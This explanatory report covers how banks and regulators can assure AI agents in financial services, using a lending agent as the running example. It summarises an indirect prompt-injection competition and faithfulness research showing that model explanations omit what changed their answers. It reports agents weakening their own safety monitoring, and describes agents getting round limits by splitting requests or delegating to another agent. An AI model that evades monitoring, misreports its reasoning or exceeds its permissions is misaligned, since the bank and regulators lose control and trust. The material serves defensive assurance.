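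EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance covers insurance systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the Act, which leaves them mostly unregulated. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems. An agent that handles health insurance claims would fall under the opinion if the Commission's draft stands, even though a wrongly rejected claim could hurt a customer as much as a high premium.

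EIOPA expects insurers to assess each system's risk and then match their controls to it. The controls cover much the same subjects as the Act, including fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight and accuracy. An insurer remains responsible for systems it buys. For a claims agent, a supervisor might expect regular checks of rejected claims and a record of who can overrule the agent, while an agent that sorts incoming post would need much lighter controls.

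ESMA took a similar approach in a May 2024 statement on retail investment services. Investment advice is not on the Act's high-risk list, but firms that use AI to give it must still act in the client's best interests under EU investment law. ESMA told boards to understand how their firms use AI, and asked firms to keep records of the data, algorithms, decision process and later changes. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. If an adviser pasted details of a client's savings into a chatbot and passed on its suggestions, the firm would have no record of how it reached its advice.

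The ECB treats AI as part of banks' risk management. In its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028, it plans to look more closely at how banks use AI, particularly generative AI. Its 2025 guide to internal models, which banks use to calculate capital, allows machine learning if the gain in performance justifies the extra complexity. A lending agent does not calculate capital, but an ECB supervisor could reasonably ask whether its gain in performance also justifies its complexity.

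Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance in December 2025 on managing the technology risks of AI under DORA. It treats AI systems as technology that a firm must list, protect and test like any other. This helps with an agent's security and suppliers, but not with the quality of its decisions. None of these four authorities' documents sets a separate standard of proof for agents, so a firm has to work out how their general expectations apply to agents.

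### Does a stated purpose suit an agent whose tasks change?

Most of the documentation the Act requires is based on a system's intended purpose. The provider states what the system is for, then assesses the risks, chooses the tests and writes the instructions to match. This works well enough for the lending agent, which may choose its own steps but always has the same job. It works badly for an office agent that summarises a contract and then ranks job applicants, because the provider can infer very little about its accuracy on one task from its accuracy on the other.

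If a provider presents its agent as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding them in one line of the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising showed the agent screening loan applicants.

DLA Piper (2026) warns that this may be a demanding standard. Many suppliers market general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with high-risk categories. Such a supplier would have to document risks for customers and tasks it knows little about, or restrict its product so tightly that some customers would no longer want it.

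The Commission has the better argument about incentives. If a disclaimer were enough, every supplier would write one and leave the whole burden to its customers, who know the least about how the model works. But the Commission's approach settles only who is responsible, not how anyone could test an agent for every task a user might think of. A supplier that tried would probably produce a very long file with little evidence about any one use.

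Changes after launch are also difficult, because agents change often and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. However, the Act does not count a change as substantial if the provider foresaw it in the original assessment, so a bank could specify in advance how its agent may change. For the lending agent, the file might allow limits up to £10,000 or the equivalent in euros, a fixed list of tools, and any new version of the language model that passes the same tests as the old one. The agent could vary its steps within those boundaries, but adding a tool for deciding mortgages would require a new assessment.

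This seems the most workable reading of the Act for agents with a settled job, though no authority has yet confirmed how wide the boundaries can be. A bank that listed fifty possible future uses would defeat the purpose of the rule. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on how suppliers and their customers share responsibility, which could settle the question before December 2027. Until then, a bank would be safer giving an agent one narrow job and blocking the others than trying to document an agent that can do anything.

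## How much can testing prove about an agent?

Testing can show that an agent's failure rate is probably below a certain figure, but it can't show that the agent never fails. The figure depends on how many tests the bank runs, and it holds only if the tests resemble real requests and the agent stays the same afterwards. UK and EU rules require testing but don't specify how much is enough. The FCA has been exploring the question with a small group of firms through AI Live Testing, but has not yet published its evaluation.

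### What a clean result supports

Suppose the bank runs the lending agent on 300 past requests and finds no wrong decisions. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

The general rule, which statisticians call the rule of three, is that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, and the 20 comes from the 1-in-20 chance of a misleading result that the tester accepts.

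| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Bad outcomes the claim still allows in 50,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 500 |
| Below 0.5% | 600 | 250 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 |
| Below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 |

After 300 clean tests, a bank still can't statistically rule out that its agent will harm 500 customers a month.

If people have to judge the answers, reaching the last row would take 5,000 hours, at ten minutes for each of 30,000 cases. Testing takes much less staff time where code can judge the results. A script can check whether any of 30,000 test runs raised a limit above £10,000 without staff approval, but it can't tell whether a customer with three part-time jobs could afford the debt. The bank should therefore expect to prove much lower failure rates for breaches of fixed rules than for poor judgement.

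Requiring a test with no errors can also reject a good agent. If the board tolerates errors in 0.5% of decisions, 600 trials without an error would support the claim that the agent meets that standard. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.25% would get through 600 trials without an error only 22% of the time. A larger test is fairer because it can allow some errors. With 5,000 trials, the bank could find up to 16 errors and still conclude that the true rate was below 0.5%.

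A bank could repeat the smaller test with new cases until one run had no errors. An agent that was wrong in exactly 0.5% of cases would have a 40% chance of at least one error-free run in ten attempts. The bank should therefore record every attempt, and a supervisor who sees one perfect result should ask how many other runs there were.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers run 30 past requests ten times each, they have 300 results but only 30 customers. The agent might always mishandle some type of customer who isn't among the 30, and repeating the same requests would never reveal it. For that kind of failure, the bound is closer to 10% than 1%.

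The test cases also have to resemble real ones. A random sample of recent requests is a good start, but it will include few cases from small groups. If one customer in 30 has told the bank about a serious illness, a sample of 300 would include about ten of them. Even if the agent handled all ten correctly, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate for these customers is below 26%. For a more useful estimate, the bank would need to test a few hundred of their requests separately.

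Even a good sample goes out of date. Many respondents quoted in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) worried about "data drift", where the data a model receives in use comes to differ from its training data. They also warned that a model's behaviour in use can differ greatly from its behaviour in testing.

Finally, the rule assumes that the agent hasn't changed. Some respondents told the FCA that suppliers continuously update large models in ways users can't see. If the supplier replaces the language model every month, the bank can observe each version on only about 50,000 real requests. Even if staff checked every request and found no failures, the lowest failure rate the bank could claim for that version would be about 1 in 17,000. Albu reports that the FCA plans to assess services delivered through agents on an ongoing basis,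 so it will have an interest in such changes.

Old results can still reduce the staff time needed for the next test. The bank could run 2,000 saved requests through both versions and ask staff to examine only those where the answers differ. If 40 differ, the review would take less than seven hours at ten minutes a case. However, this comparison would miss any mistakes that both versions make.

### Long tasks and repeated runs

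An agent that is 99% reliable at each step is much less reliable over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins the result, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To succeed 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Multiplying the scores for separate steps can give too pessimistic an estimate, because agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, and some mistakes don't affect the outcome. The estimate can also be too optimistic if an early error makes later ones more likely. The bank should therefore measure success over whole requests. It still needs the record of the steps, since the agent could reach the right answer after opening a file it had no reason to read.

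Repeating the same request tests whether an agent succeeds consistently, not just once. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every request, while another always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. Testing each request once would not distinguish them, but over eight runs, the first gets only 43% of requests right every time, compared with 90% for the second. The second would be easier to manage if the requests it failed had something in common, such as income from self-employment, because the bank could send those requests to staff.

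### What reliability research measures

Researchers have started to turn these ideas into standard measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes scoring several properties from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table applies four of these scores to the lending agent, using invented results.

| Property | How testers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task several times and see how often the outcome changes | A request that the agent gets right in 97 of 100 runs scores 0.88; one it gets right in 50 scores 0 |
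| Robustness | Divide accuracy when something breaks by normal accuracy | 94% when the income service fails, against 99.5% normally, scores 0.94 |
| Predictability | Check whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong | A score of 0.5 means its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | Count the tasks completed without breaking a fixed constraint | 9,990 of 10,000 letters with no other customer's data scores 0.999 |

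No single score is enough. For example, an agent that wrongly refused the same customer every time would score perfectly on consistency. If the lending agent refers cases partly according to its own confidence, predictability may be the most useful extra measure, because an agent that was equally confident in its good and bad decisions would refer the wrong ones.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, adds two properties for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether people can recover from the agent's failures and whether they can govern it. It also notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A failure rate of 0.5% could mean 250 clumsy letters a month, or 249 clumsy letters and one that sends a customer's bank statements to a stranger. The bank should report serious failures separately, and will need far more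 tests to establish a low upper bound on their rate.

The same review warns that one agent may seem better than another only because the chosen tasks suit it. Public leaderboards are therefore weak evidence for a bank, since an agent that does well at research or coding may still misread a payslip.

### Why attack tests give no failure rate

An attacker might hide instructions in a payslip, a method called prompt injection. This is hard to test for because attackers keep changing the wording until something works.

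*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. The attacks covered 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attackers had to change what the agent did without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

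Both models are more than a year old and their developers have released newer ones, so a bank shouldn't treat these rates as current. The patterns in the attacks may stay relevant for longer. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which, according to the paper, suggests a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, did not work on any of the closed models. Results from another model could overstate or understate the risk, so a bank has to test attacks on the model it uses.

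Even with a current success rate, the bank could not predict how often attacks will succeed against its agent, because that also depends on how many people attack it, how skilled they are and how often they try. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working. If ten requests a month contain an attack, the bank could expect about one success every 20 months. If one determined fraudster makes 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Once an attack works, the fraudster can reuse it or sell it.

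For the same reason, the bank can't apply the rule of three to 300 failed attacks. Real attackers don't pick methods at random from the testers' list. The test does show that these testers, with the time and access they had, did not succeed. The report should say who they were, how much time and access they had, and whether they could see the agent's responses and adapt to them. After fixing a weakness, the bank should try new attacks as well as the old ones, since the old ones might fail only because engineers blocked their exact wording.

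The bank would be wise to assume that an attack will eventually work, and to limit through permissions what it could achieve.

### What firms asked the FCA about testing

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025, partly to find out how firms could provide evidence of good outcomes from advanced AI. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. The other 52 came from consultancies, technology companies, universities, trade associations and others, some of which sell AI testing and would benefit if regulators demanded more of it.

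Almost all respondents said it was hard to decide how much testing and monitoring was enough. They asked whether 90% accuracy would do or a firm needed 95%, and how the answer should vary between uses. For the lending agent, the difference would be 2,500 wrong decisions a month. A test of 100 cases is too small to distinguish between the two, because 93 correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy from about 86% to 97%.

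Respondents also wondered whether an AI system was ready once it did as well as a person or had to do much better. One firm said people tend to expect near-perfect AI even when it already does better than a human could. Matching human accuracy seems a fair starting point, but accuracy doesn't measure how errors spread. Forty staff make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice them. An agent can make the same mistake about every customer with a certain type of payslip, so the bank should look for patterns in its errors as well as counting them.

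The feedback summary records respondents' views and includes no answers from the FCA. Some firms wanted the FCA to publish performance benchmarks, including the range of results seen in similar uses. Those benchmarks would let the bank compare the lending agent's 0.5% error rate with other lenders' rates.

### Who takes part in AI Live Testing, and what the FCA examines

The FCA's AI live testing scheme is for firms that have a working prototype, have tested it and plan to use it with customers within months. The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a British company that tests AI systems. Advai (2025) reported 52 applications for the first cohort, from which the FCA chose seven firms. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) lists them as Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl.

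Eight more firms began testing in April 2026, according to Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications*: Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, UBS, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group, again through Scottish Widows. Their uses include payments made by agents, money laundering checks and help with investments. The published descriptions do not mention an agent that decides credit limits, so the bank could not assume that anyone had tested a system like its own.

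The FCA examines the whole system and how the firm uses it. It thinks it can understand an AI system's risks and benefits only in the context of a specific use (Towers, 2026, *AI Live Testing*). That is another reason for the bank to test the finished agent.

The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued in January 2026, divides the work into three phases:

1. **Discovery.** The firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
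2. **Framework validation.** They assess whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks.
3. **System testing.** The firm runs the system with real customers, usually for about six months, and measures it against the agreed risks. The firm and the FCA evaluate the findings together.

The second phase may be the most valuable to other firms because it directly addresses whether a set of tests is good enough for a particular use. So far only the participants know how those discussions went. The FCA drew on the scheme for its October examples of good and poor practice, but it has delayed publishing a full evaluation from spring 2026 to the end of that year, and now to the first quarter of 2027.

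### What taking part gives a firm

A participant gets advice from people who know the rules and people who know how to test AI. The FCA may also give the participant individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement where appropriate. Individual guidance could be valuable to the manager of the lending agent because it would apply to the bank's own circumstances. An FCA waiver would not remove the bank's duties to the ICO or the PRA.

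Participants do not get a certificate, and under its terms the scheme does not cover auditing, technical certification or compliance with other frameworks. Acceptance does not show that a system is safe, because it depends partly on how innovative the use is and on having a mix of firms. The FCA can end a firm's participation at any time, and a material change to the use may require a new discussion.

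A few firms asked for a safe harbour, which would give some regulatory comfort to anyone who shared their test failures. The terms do not include one. Without it, firms that fear enforcement may share only their successes, but a general promise could also protect a firm that found serious harm and carried on. The FCA's option of giving guidance case by case seems a reasonable compromise, although it leaves firms unsure of their position when they apply.

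### Releasing the agent in stages

A bank that doesn't join the scheme can gather much of the same evidence by releasing its agent gradually. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) suggests, in an example about loans, limiting the number of loans during testing, adding historical data, increasing human oversight and having a clear "stop button" procedure. The example involves a predictive model, but the same steps suit an agent. The table shows one possible plan for the lending agent.

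| Stage | What the agent does | What the bank can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without effect | Recommends an answer to each real request for a month, while the existing process decides | How it handles current documents, and where it disagrees with staff | How customers react to its decisions |
| Small limits | Decides 1,000 randomly chosen requests a month, with increases of up to £500 | Complaints, requests for review and how quickly customers use the new credit | Whether it can judge larger increases |
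| Wider limits | Decides 10,000 requests a month, with increases of up to £2,000 | Less common errors, and differences between groups of customers | Very rare failures, and its performance in a recession |

During the first stage, staff should not see the agent's answers, or the bank would lose its independent comparison. The bank needs its DPIA before this stage begins, because the agent will already be using real customers' data.

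The second stage limits the damage the agent can do while the bank learns how well it performs. Even if the agent wrongly approved all 1,000 requests, the extra credit would total at most £500,000 a month. The customers are real, though, so the Consumer Duty and the rules on automated decisions apply from the first customer. Choosing requests at random also matters, because the agent would look better than it is if staff gave it only easy ones.

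Results from small increases may not apply to large ones, so each wider limit needs its own evidence. A customer who wants another £500 may be in a very different position from one who wants £5,000, and higher limits attract more capable fraudsters.

The bank should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before it sees the results. It might require that the agent never exceeded its limits and that its error rate, measured by staff rechecking a random sample, was within the board's tolerance. The FCA's loan example also suggests comparing approval rates and loan terms across demographic groups and regions. A large gap between groups should delay the lending agent's next stage until the bank can explain the gap.

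Waiting for conclusive arrears figures would take too long. To have a good chance of telling a 3% arrears rate from a 2% one, the bank would need nearly 4,000 customers approved by the agent and as many approved by the existing process. If the agent approved 600 of its 1,000 requests each month, reaching that number would take more than six months, and the bank would then have to wait for arrears to appear. The bank will have to widen the limits based on earlier signs and keep following the first group for the full year.

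When the supplier releases a new language model, the bank can briefly run it on the same requests as the old one, while acting only on the old one's decisions. At about 1,670 requests a day, three days would give the bank roughly 5,000 current cases to compare them on, provided that the supplier keeps the old version available.

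## Can permissions, logs and stop controls prove that an agent stayed within limits?

Permissions and limits can prove that an agent could not take certain actions, as long as every route to those actions passes through them. Logs can show what the agent did, and stop drills can show that staff can halt it. A limit in ordinary code works the same way whatever the language model produces, whereas tests of the agent's judgement only estimate how often it fails. Regulators have required this kind of proof for years in algorithmic trading, where software decides on orders and sends them to exchanges.

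### What trading firms already have to prove

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6 that has applied since January 2018. It doesn't cover the lending agent, because that agent doesn't trade, but most of the standard's controls have a close equivalent for lending.

| Control | What RTS 6 requires | Nearest equivalent for the lending agent |
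|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests in a separate environment, sign-off by a designated person, and preset limits on orders, positions and markets | Tests on a copy of the bank's systems, and a cap for each stage of release |
| Order limits | Blocks on orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and a cut-out after a set number of repeated trades | Caps on each customer's limit, on total new credit per day and on changes per hour |
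| Real-time alerts | An alert within five seconds of the event | An alert when approvals or total new credit jump |
| Kill function | Power to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Power to cut off the agent's access and cancel changes that have not taken effect |
| Annual self-assessment and validation | A report that the risk function writes, internal audit checks and senior management approves | A yearly report on whether each control still works |

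Some of these requirements are precise. In the annual exercise, for example, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months. But while regulators require a maximum order value, they leave each firm to set and justify its own, much as the PRA leaves a bank's board to set its tolerance for model errors.

The UK kept RTS 6 after Brexit, with some amendments, and firms must also follow related provisions in the FCA Handbook, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*. The PRA has its own algorithmic trading rules for the firms it supervises. The FCA's priorities for wholesale markets in March 2026 included robust trading controls, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA regulatory priorities report 2026 wholesale markets and wholesale buy side* (2026).

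An investment firm that let a language-model agent trade would probably have to comply with RTS 6 in full. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, treats trading as algorithmic if software sets even one feature of an order, such as its timing or price, even if a trader authorises each order. ESMA suggests retesting after a firm retrains a machine learning component, and wants national supervisors to check how firms' annual self-assessments cover AI. It also expects a firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

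### What the FCA found when it read the evidence

For the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), supervisors read the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten firms that trade with their own money. They checked whether each firm had addressed every part of RTS 6 and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. This is about the closest public example of a UK regulator assessing a set of assurance files on autonomous software.

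All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Most of the weaknesses were in the evidence for controls and in who was responsible for them. Some self-assessments left out whole topics, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training. Some firms had not recorded who owned a control, and some compliance staff did not understand the controls well. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on their suppliers' simulations.

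The better firms kept an inventory that described how each algorithm should behave, who owned it, who could operate it and which risk limits applied. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. A bank could copy both practices for its agents.

The FCA gave each of the ten firms individual feedback and required formal attestations from two that they had made or would make the necessary improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). A firm with patchy documents but working controls can therefore expect a request to improve before it faces a fine.

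### How Citigroup's controls failed

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created a basket worth $444 billion in the order system. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the FCA. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells an order in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

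In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA on the case.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that a firm can have several layers of control and still lack protection. A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block is a warning the trader can dismiss. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York did. London's hard block on any single share in a basket was set at $2 billion, which the firm later cut to $250 million. The order set off 711 alerts in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through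 the rest.

Monitoring failed too. One team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was on leave, and its stand-ins did not react to 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. The firm had tested its systems one at a time and never tested an order passing through all of them.

A list of these controls would have seemed adequate, since it included limits, warnings and two monitoring teams. An examiner would have had to send an absurd order through a test copy of the whole chain to find the weakness. The fines also reflected more than this one incident, because the PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018 and the firm's own staff had identified weaknesses.

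### What carries over to the lending agent

A credit limit is a number, like the value of an order, so software can compare it with a ceiling without understanding why the agent chose it. The agent's letters are harder to control. A letter might give the wrong reason for a refusal or promise a review that the bank doesn't offer, and a numerical ceiling can't prevent either error. The bank could use fixed wording for the important parts and have ordinary code insert the figures.

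Agents also have more ways to reach a result than trading algorithms, which usually affect the market only by sending orders that all pass through the same checks. When a customer is at the £10,000 ceiling, an agent might use another tool to open a second card. Someone has to list every tool that can increase what a customer may borrow and put the same check on all of them.

Replaying old data is also less convincing for agents, because a language model may respond differently to the same input, while a conventional trading algorithm normally produces the same orders from the same market data. A firm using a language-model agent therefore has to rely more on limits on what the agent can do than a traditional trading firm does with its algorithms.

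### Identity and permissions

The lending agent needs its own identity in the bank's systems, separate from those of staff and other agents. Under RTS 6, trading firms must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. A bank whose agents share a login could not tell which agent was responsible for a credit limit.

Permissions work best when enforced by a gateway, which is ordinary software between the language model and the bank's systems. For each customer's request, the gateway could issue a permission that covers only that customer's file and expires when the request closes. Instructions hidden in a payslip might still mislead the agent, since attackers have succeeded against every leading model in public tests, but the agent could not fetch another customer's statements.

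Permissions prove that certain actions were unavailable to the agent. An examiner should take the list of permissions from the access system itself, not from a policy document. The examiner could then use the agent's credentials in a test copy of the system to check that the gateway refuses every attempt to open the wrong customer's file, close an account or widen the agent's own permissions.

Permissions tend to fail because the agent gains more access than was approved. An engineer may widen its access to fix a fault, and nobody reverses the change afterwards. The bank can catch this by comparing the agent's current permissions with the approved list every night. An agent can also get around its limits by asking a second agent to do something the first isn't allowed to do. The bank can prevent this by checking the permissions of whichever agent started the request.

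### Limits outside the model

The gateway should enforce the limit, because an instruction to the model such as "never raise a limit above £10,000" is not a limit in this sense. The model might misread it, or an attacker might get the model to ignore it. The FCA found that many trading firms similarly check orders on an internal server, so that an order that breaks a limit can't leave the firm.

ESMA expects hard blocks to resist splitting, where someone breaks a forbidden order into smaller permitted ones. If the bank capped each increase at £3,000, the agent could still take a customer from £2,000 to £8,000 in two steps. The bank should also cap the total increase for each customer over, say, six months.

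The agent also needs a cap on the whole portfolio, which is the control Citigroup's London desk lacked. If the agent normally approves about 1,000 of the 1,500 requests it decides each day, with an average increase of £2,000, it adds about £2 million of credit a day. If a fault made it approve all 1,500, it would add £3 million, but a hard block at £2.5 million would stop it first.

An examiner can test a limit at its edges, with requests for £9,999, £10,000 and £10,001, amounts in euros, and two simultaneous requests for the same customer. The examiner can then search the bank's card ledger, the official record of accounts, for card limits that the agent raised above £10,000 without a matching approval. There should be none. The search covers every real decision, so its result does not depend on the choice of test cases.

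A limit can work as designed and still be set at the wrong level. A £10,000 loan ceiling gives little protection to a customer who earns £12,000 a year, just as a $2 billion block did little to protect Citigroup. Staying within a limit also doesn't prove that the agent's decisions are sound, because it could keep every loan below £10,000 and still lend badly.

### Approval gates

An approval gate holds an action until a person authorises it. It can prove that a named person agreed to a specific action, but only if the gateway ties the approval to the exact customer and amount. If the approval records only a "yes", an employee could approve £11,000 and the agent could then set £16,000. An examiner can check this by changing the amount after approval to see whether the gateway still accepts it. The examiner should also try to use one approval twice, and to create one with the agent's credentials.

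The gate doesn't show whether the person thought about the request. Showing that requires the separate evidence on human review. If the gate sends staff hundreds of routine approval requests a day, they will probably dismiss them, just as Citigroup's trader dismissed the alerts. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order details again. Staff who had to type the new credit limit themselves would be more likely to notice an extra zero.

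The bank will sometimes have a good reason to override a hard block. RTS 6 is a useful model because it allows exceptions only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

### What a log must hold

A log should let an investigator reconstruct an action months later without querying the agent. To do this for the lending agent, the log needs six kinds of entry.

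| Entry | What the bank records | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The language model, instructions, tools, permissions and lending rules in use | Which configuration made the decision, and which other customers it affected |
| Inputs | The documents and data the agent opened, and the figures it took from them | Whether the source or the reading of it was wrong |
| Tool calls | Each call, with the exact values sent and the reply | The step where the error began |
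| Approvals | Who approved what, and what their screen showed | Whether a person authorised this exact action |
| Result | The old and new limits, and the letter as sent | What changed for the customer |
| Time | A time from a synchronised clock, and a number linking every entry for the request | The order of events across several systems |

In the savings example, a log of results alone would show only a refusal. If the log also included inputs and tool calls, an investigator could trace the error to the £400 that the agent had mislabelled as a loan repayment. If the version entries showed that the mistake came from new instructions, live for nine days, the bank would know to check about 13,500 decisions for the same error.

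RTS 6 sets a fixed format for high-frequency traders' order records, including a code for the person or algorithm behind each investment decision, and requires them to keep the records for five years. All trading firms under RTS 6 must also record when they made each material change to their trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. The AI Act's logging duties do not yet have a standard this detailed.

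The gateway should write the log, because it handles every call and has no part in the decision. If the language model wrote the entries, the log would be only as reliable as the model. The log also has to contain enough evidence to check a decision without rerunning it, in case the supplier has retired the model.

### Detecting changes to the log

The bank can use hashes to reveal tampering with its log. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, then after someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

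Someone who controls the entire log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, the bank can send the latest hash every hour to a system run by a different team or to an outside company. An examiner can then recalculate the chain and compare it with those copies. New entries stay exposed until the next hash is sent, which can take up to an hour.

Hashes also help with data protection. If the bank deletes a payslip but keeps its hash and the income figure the agent extracted, it can later check whether a payslip from the customer is the same file. But it could no longer show how the agent misread the original, so it may want to keep documents for disputed cases longer.

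An intact hash chain shows that nobody changed the log entries after the gateway wrote them, but it can't reveal actions that were never logged. To find those, the bank has to compare the log with an independent record, as trading firms do when they reconcile their logs with those of exchanges and brokers. If the card ledger shows 30,412 limit changes by the agent in a month and the log shows 30,409, the bank has three changes to explain. A missing entry might be due to a harmless delay at midnight on the last day, or it might mean the agent can make changes without going through the gateway.

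### The agent's account of its reasons

The agent's own explanation of a refusal is weaker evidence than the log, because it may not match what produced the decision.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

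Other Anthropic researchers studied a model's internal workings that year as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, got more encouraging results when it repeated the experiment with hints that were too complicated for the model to use without working through them in writing. The model's written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used them.

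This suggests that the lending agent's written reasoning may be a reasonable guide to a long affordability calculation, because the model probably needs to write out the steps. It is a much poorer guide to whether a single detail, such as a payment to a mosque, made refusal more likely, and unfair treatment often depends on such details. The bank can get better evidence by rerunning requests with the detail changed, as in the test with union payments.

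The bank should still keep the agent's explanation, in a field labelled as the agent's own, because it may help an investigator decide where to look. An investment firm could not rely on such explanations alone to meet ESMA's expectation that firms can explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

### Alerts and independent monitoring

Alerts show that the bank could have noticed a problem in time to act, but only if somebody reads them. In an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size or urgency, and staff dealt with them in sequence. They saw the alert about one half of a linked pair of orders only after the market's closing auction ended, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

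The number of alerts therefore matters as much as their speed. If 1% of the lending agent's 1,500 daily decisions trigger an alert, staff have 15 to examine. At 10% they have 150, and will probably start closing them unread. An examiner could plant a fault in a test copy of the agent, such as a sudden run of approvals for customers without payslips, and time the staff's response. August would be a good time for this test because the usual team may be on holiday.

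In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. A bank should therefore deny its agent permission to change the alerts, limits or logs that apply to it, and have a separate team control them. RTS 6 applies the same principle to people. The trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it, but so does a risk function that does not report to the trader. The monitoring system should also raise an alert when records stop arriving, since silence could mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitoring has failed.

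### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Staff should stop the lending agent by cutting off its access at the gateway, because typing "stop" to the language model works only if the model complies. Cutting off access can leave work half-finished. If it happens after a customer's credit limit has gone up but before the letter goes out, the customer has new credit and no explanation. The bank needs a list of such cases and a member of staff to finish or reverse each one.

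A drill can prove that the stop control works. Staff give the stop order at an unannounced time, and the examiner measures the gap between the order and the agent's last action in the card ledger. At 1,500 decisions spread evenly over a day, a 15-minute delay would allow about 16 more decisions. A faulty agent might work much faster than usual, so the bank also needs a cap on changes per hour. If the cap is 200 and the gateway spreads it evenly over the hour, the agent could make at most 50 changes in 15 minutes. Drills should also take place at night and on weekends, when the only person with authority to stop the agent may be asleep.

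A stop control cannot reverse what an agent has already done. The kill function in RTS 6 cancels only unexecuted orders, and Citigroup had to deal with the $1.4 billion it had already sold. The algorithm was selling in portions, so most of the order could still be cancelled, which is partly why the damage was not far greater.

The bank could create a similar delay by holding each increase for 24 hours before the customer could use it. If staff found a fault in that time, they could cancel the day's increases before anyone had borrowed the money. Customers who needed credit urgently would dislike the wait, so the bank might apply it only to increases above £1,000.

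The bank can lower a customer's credit limit, but the customer still owes any money already spent. It can correct a wrongful refusal, but by then the customer may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. To show that it can put mistakes right, the bank could have staff treat 20 past decisions as wrong and work out, in a test copy of the system, what they could reverse and what would require compensation.

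## What would the evidence for one lending agent look like?

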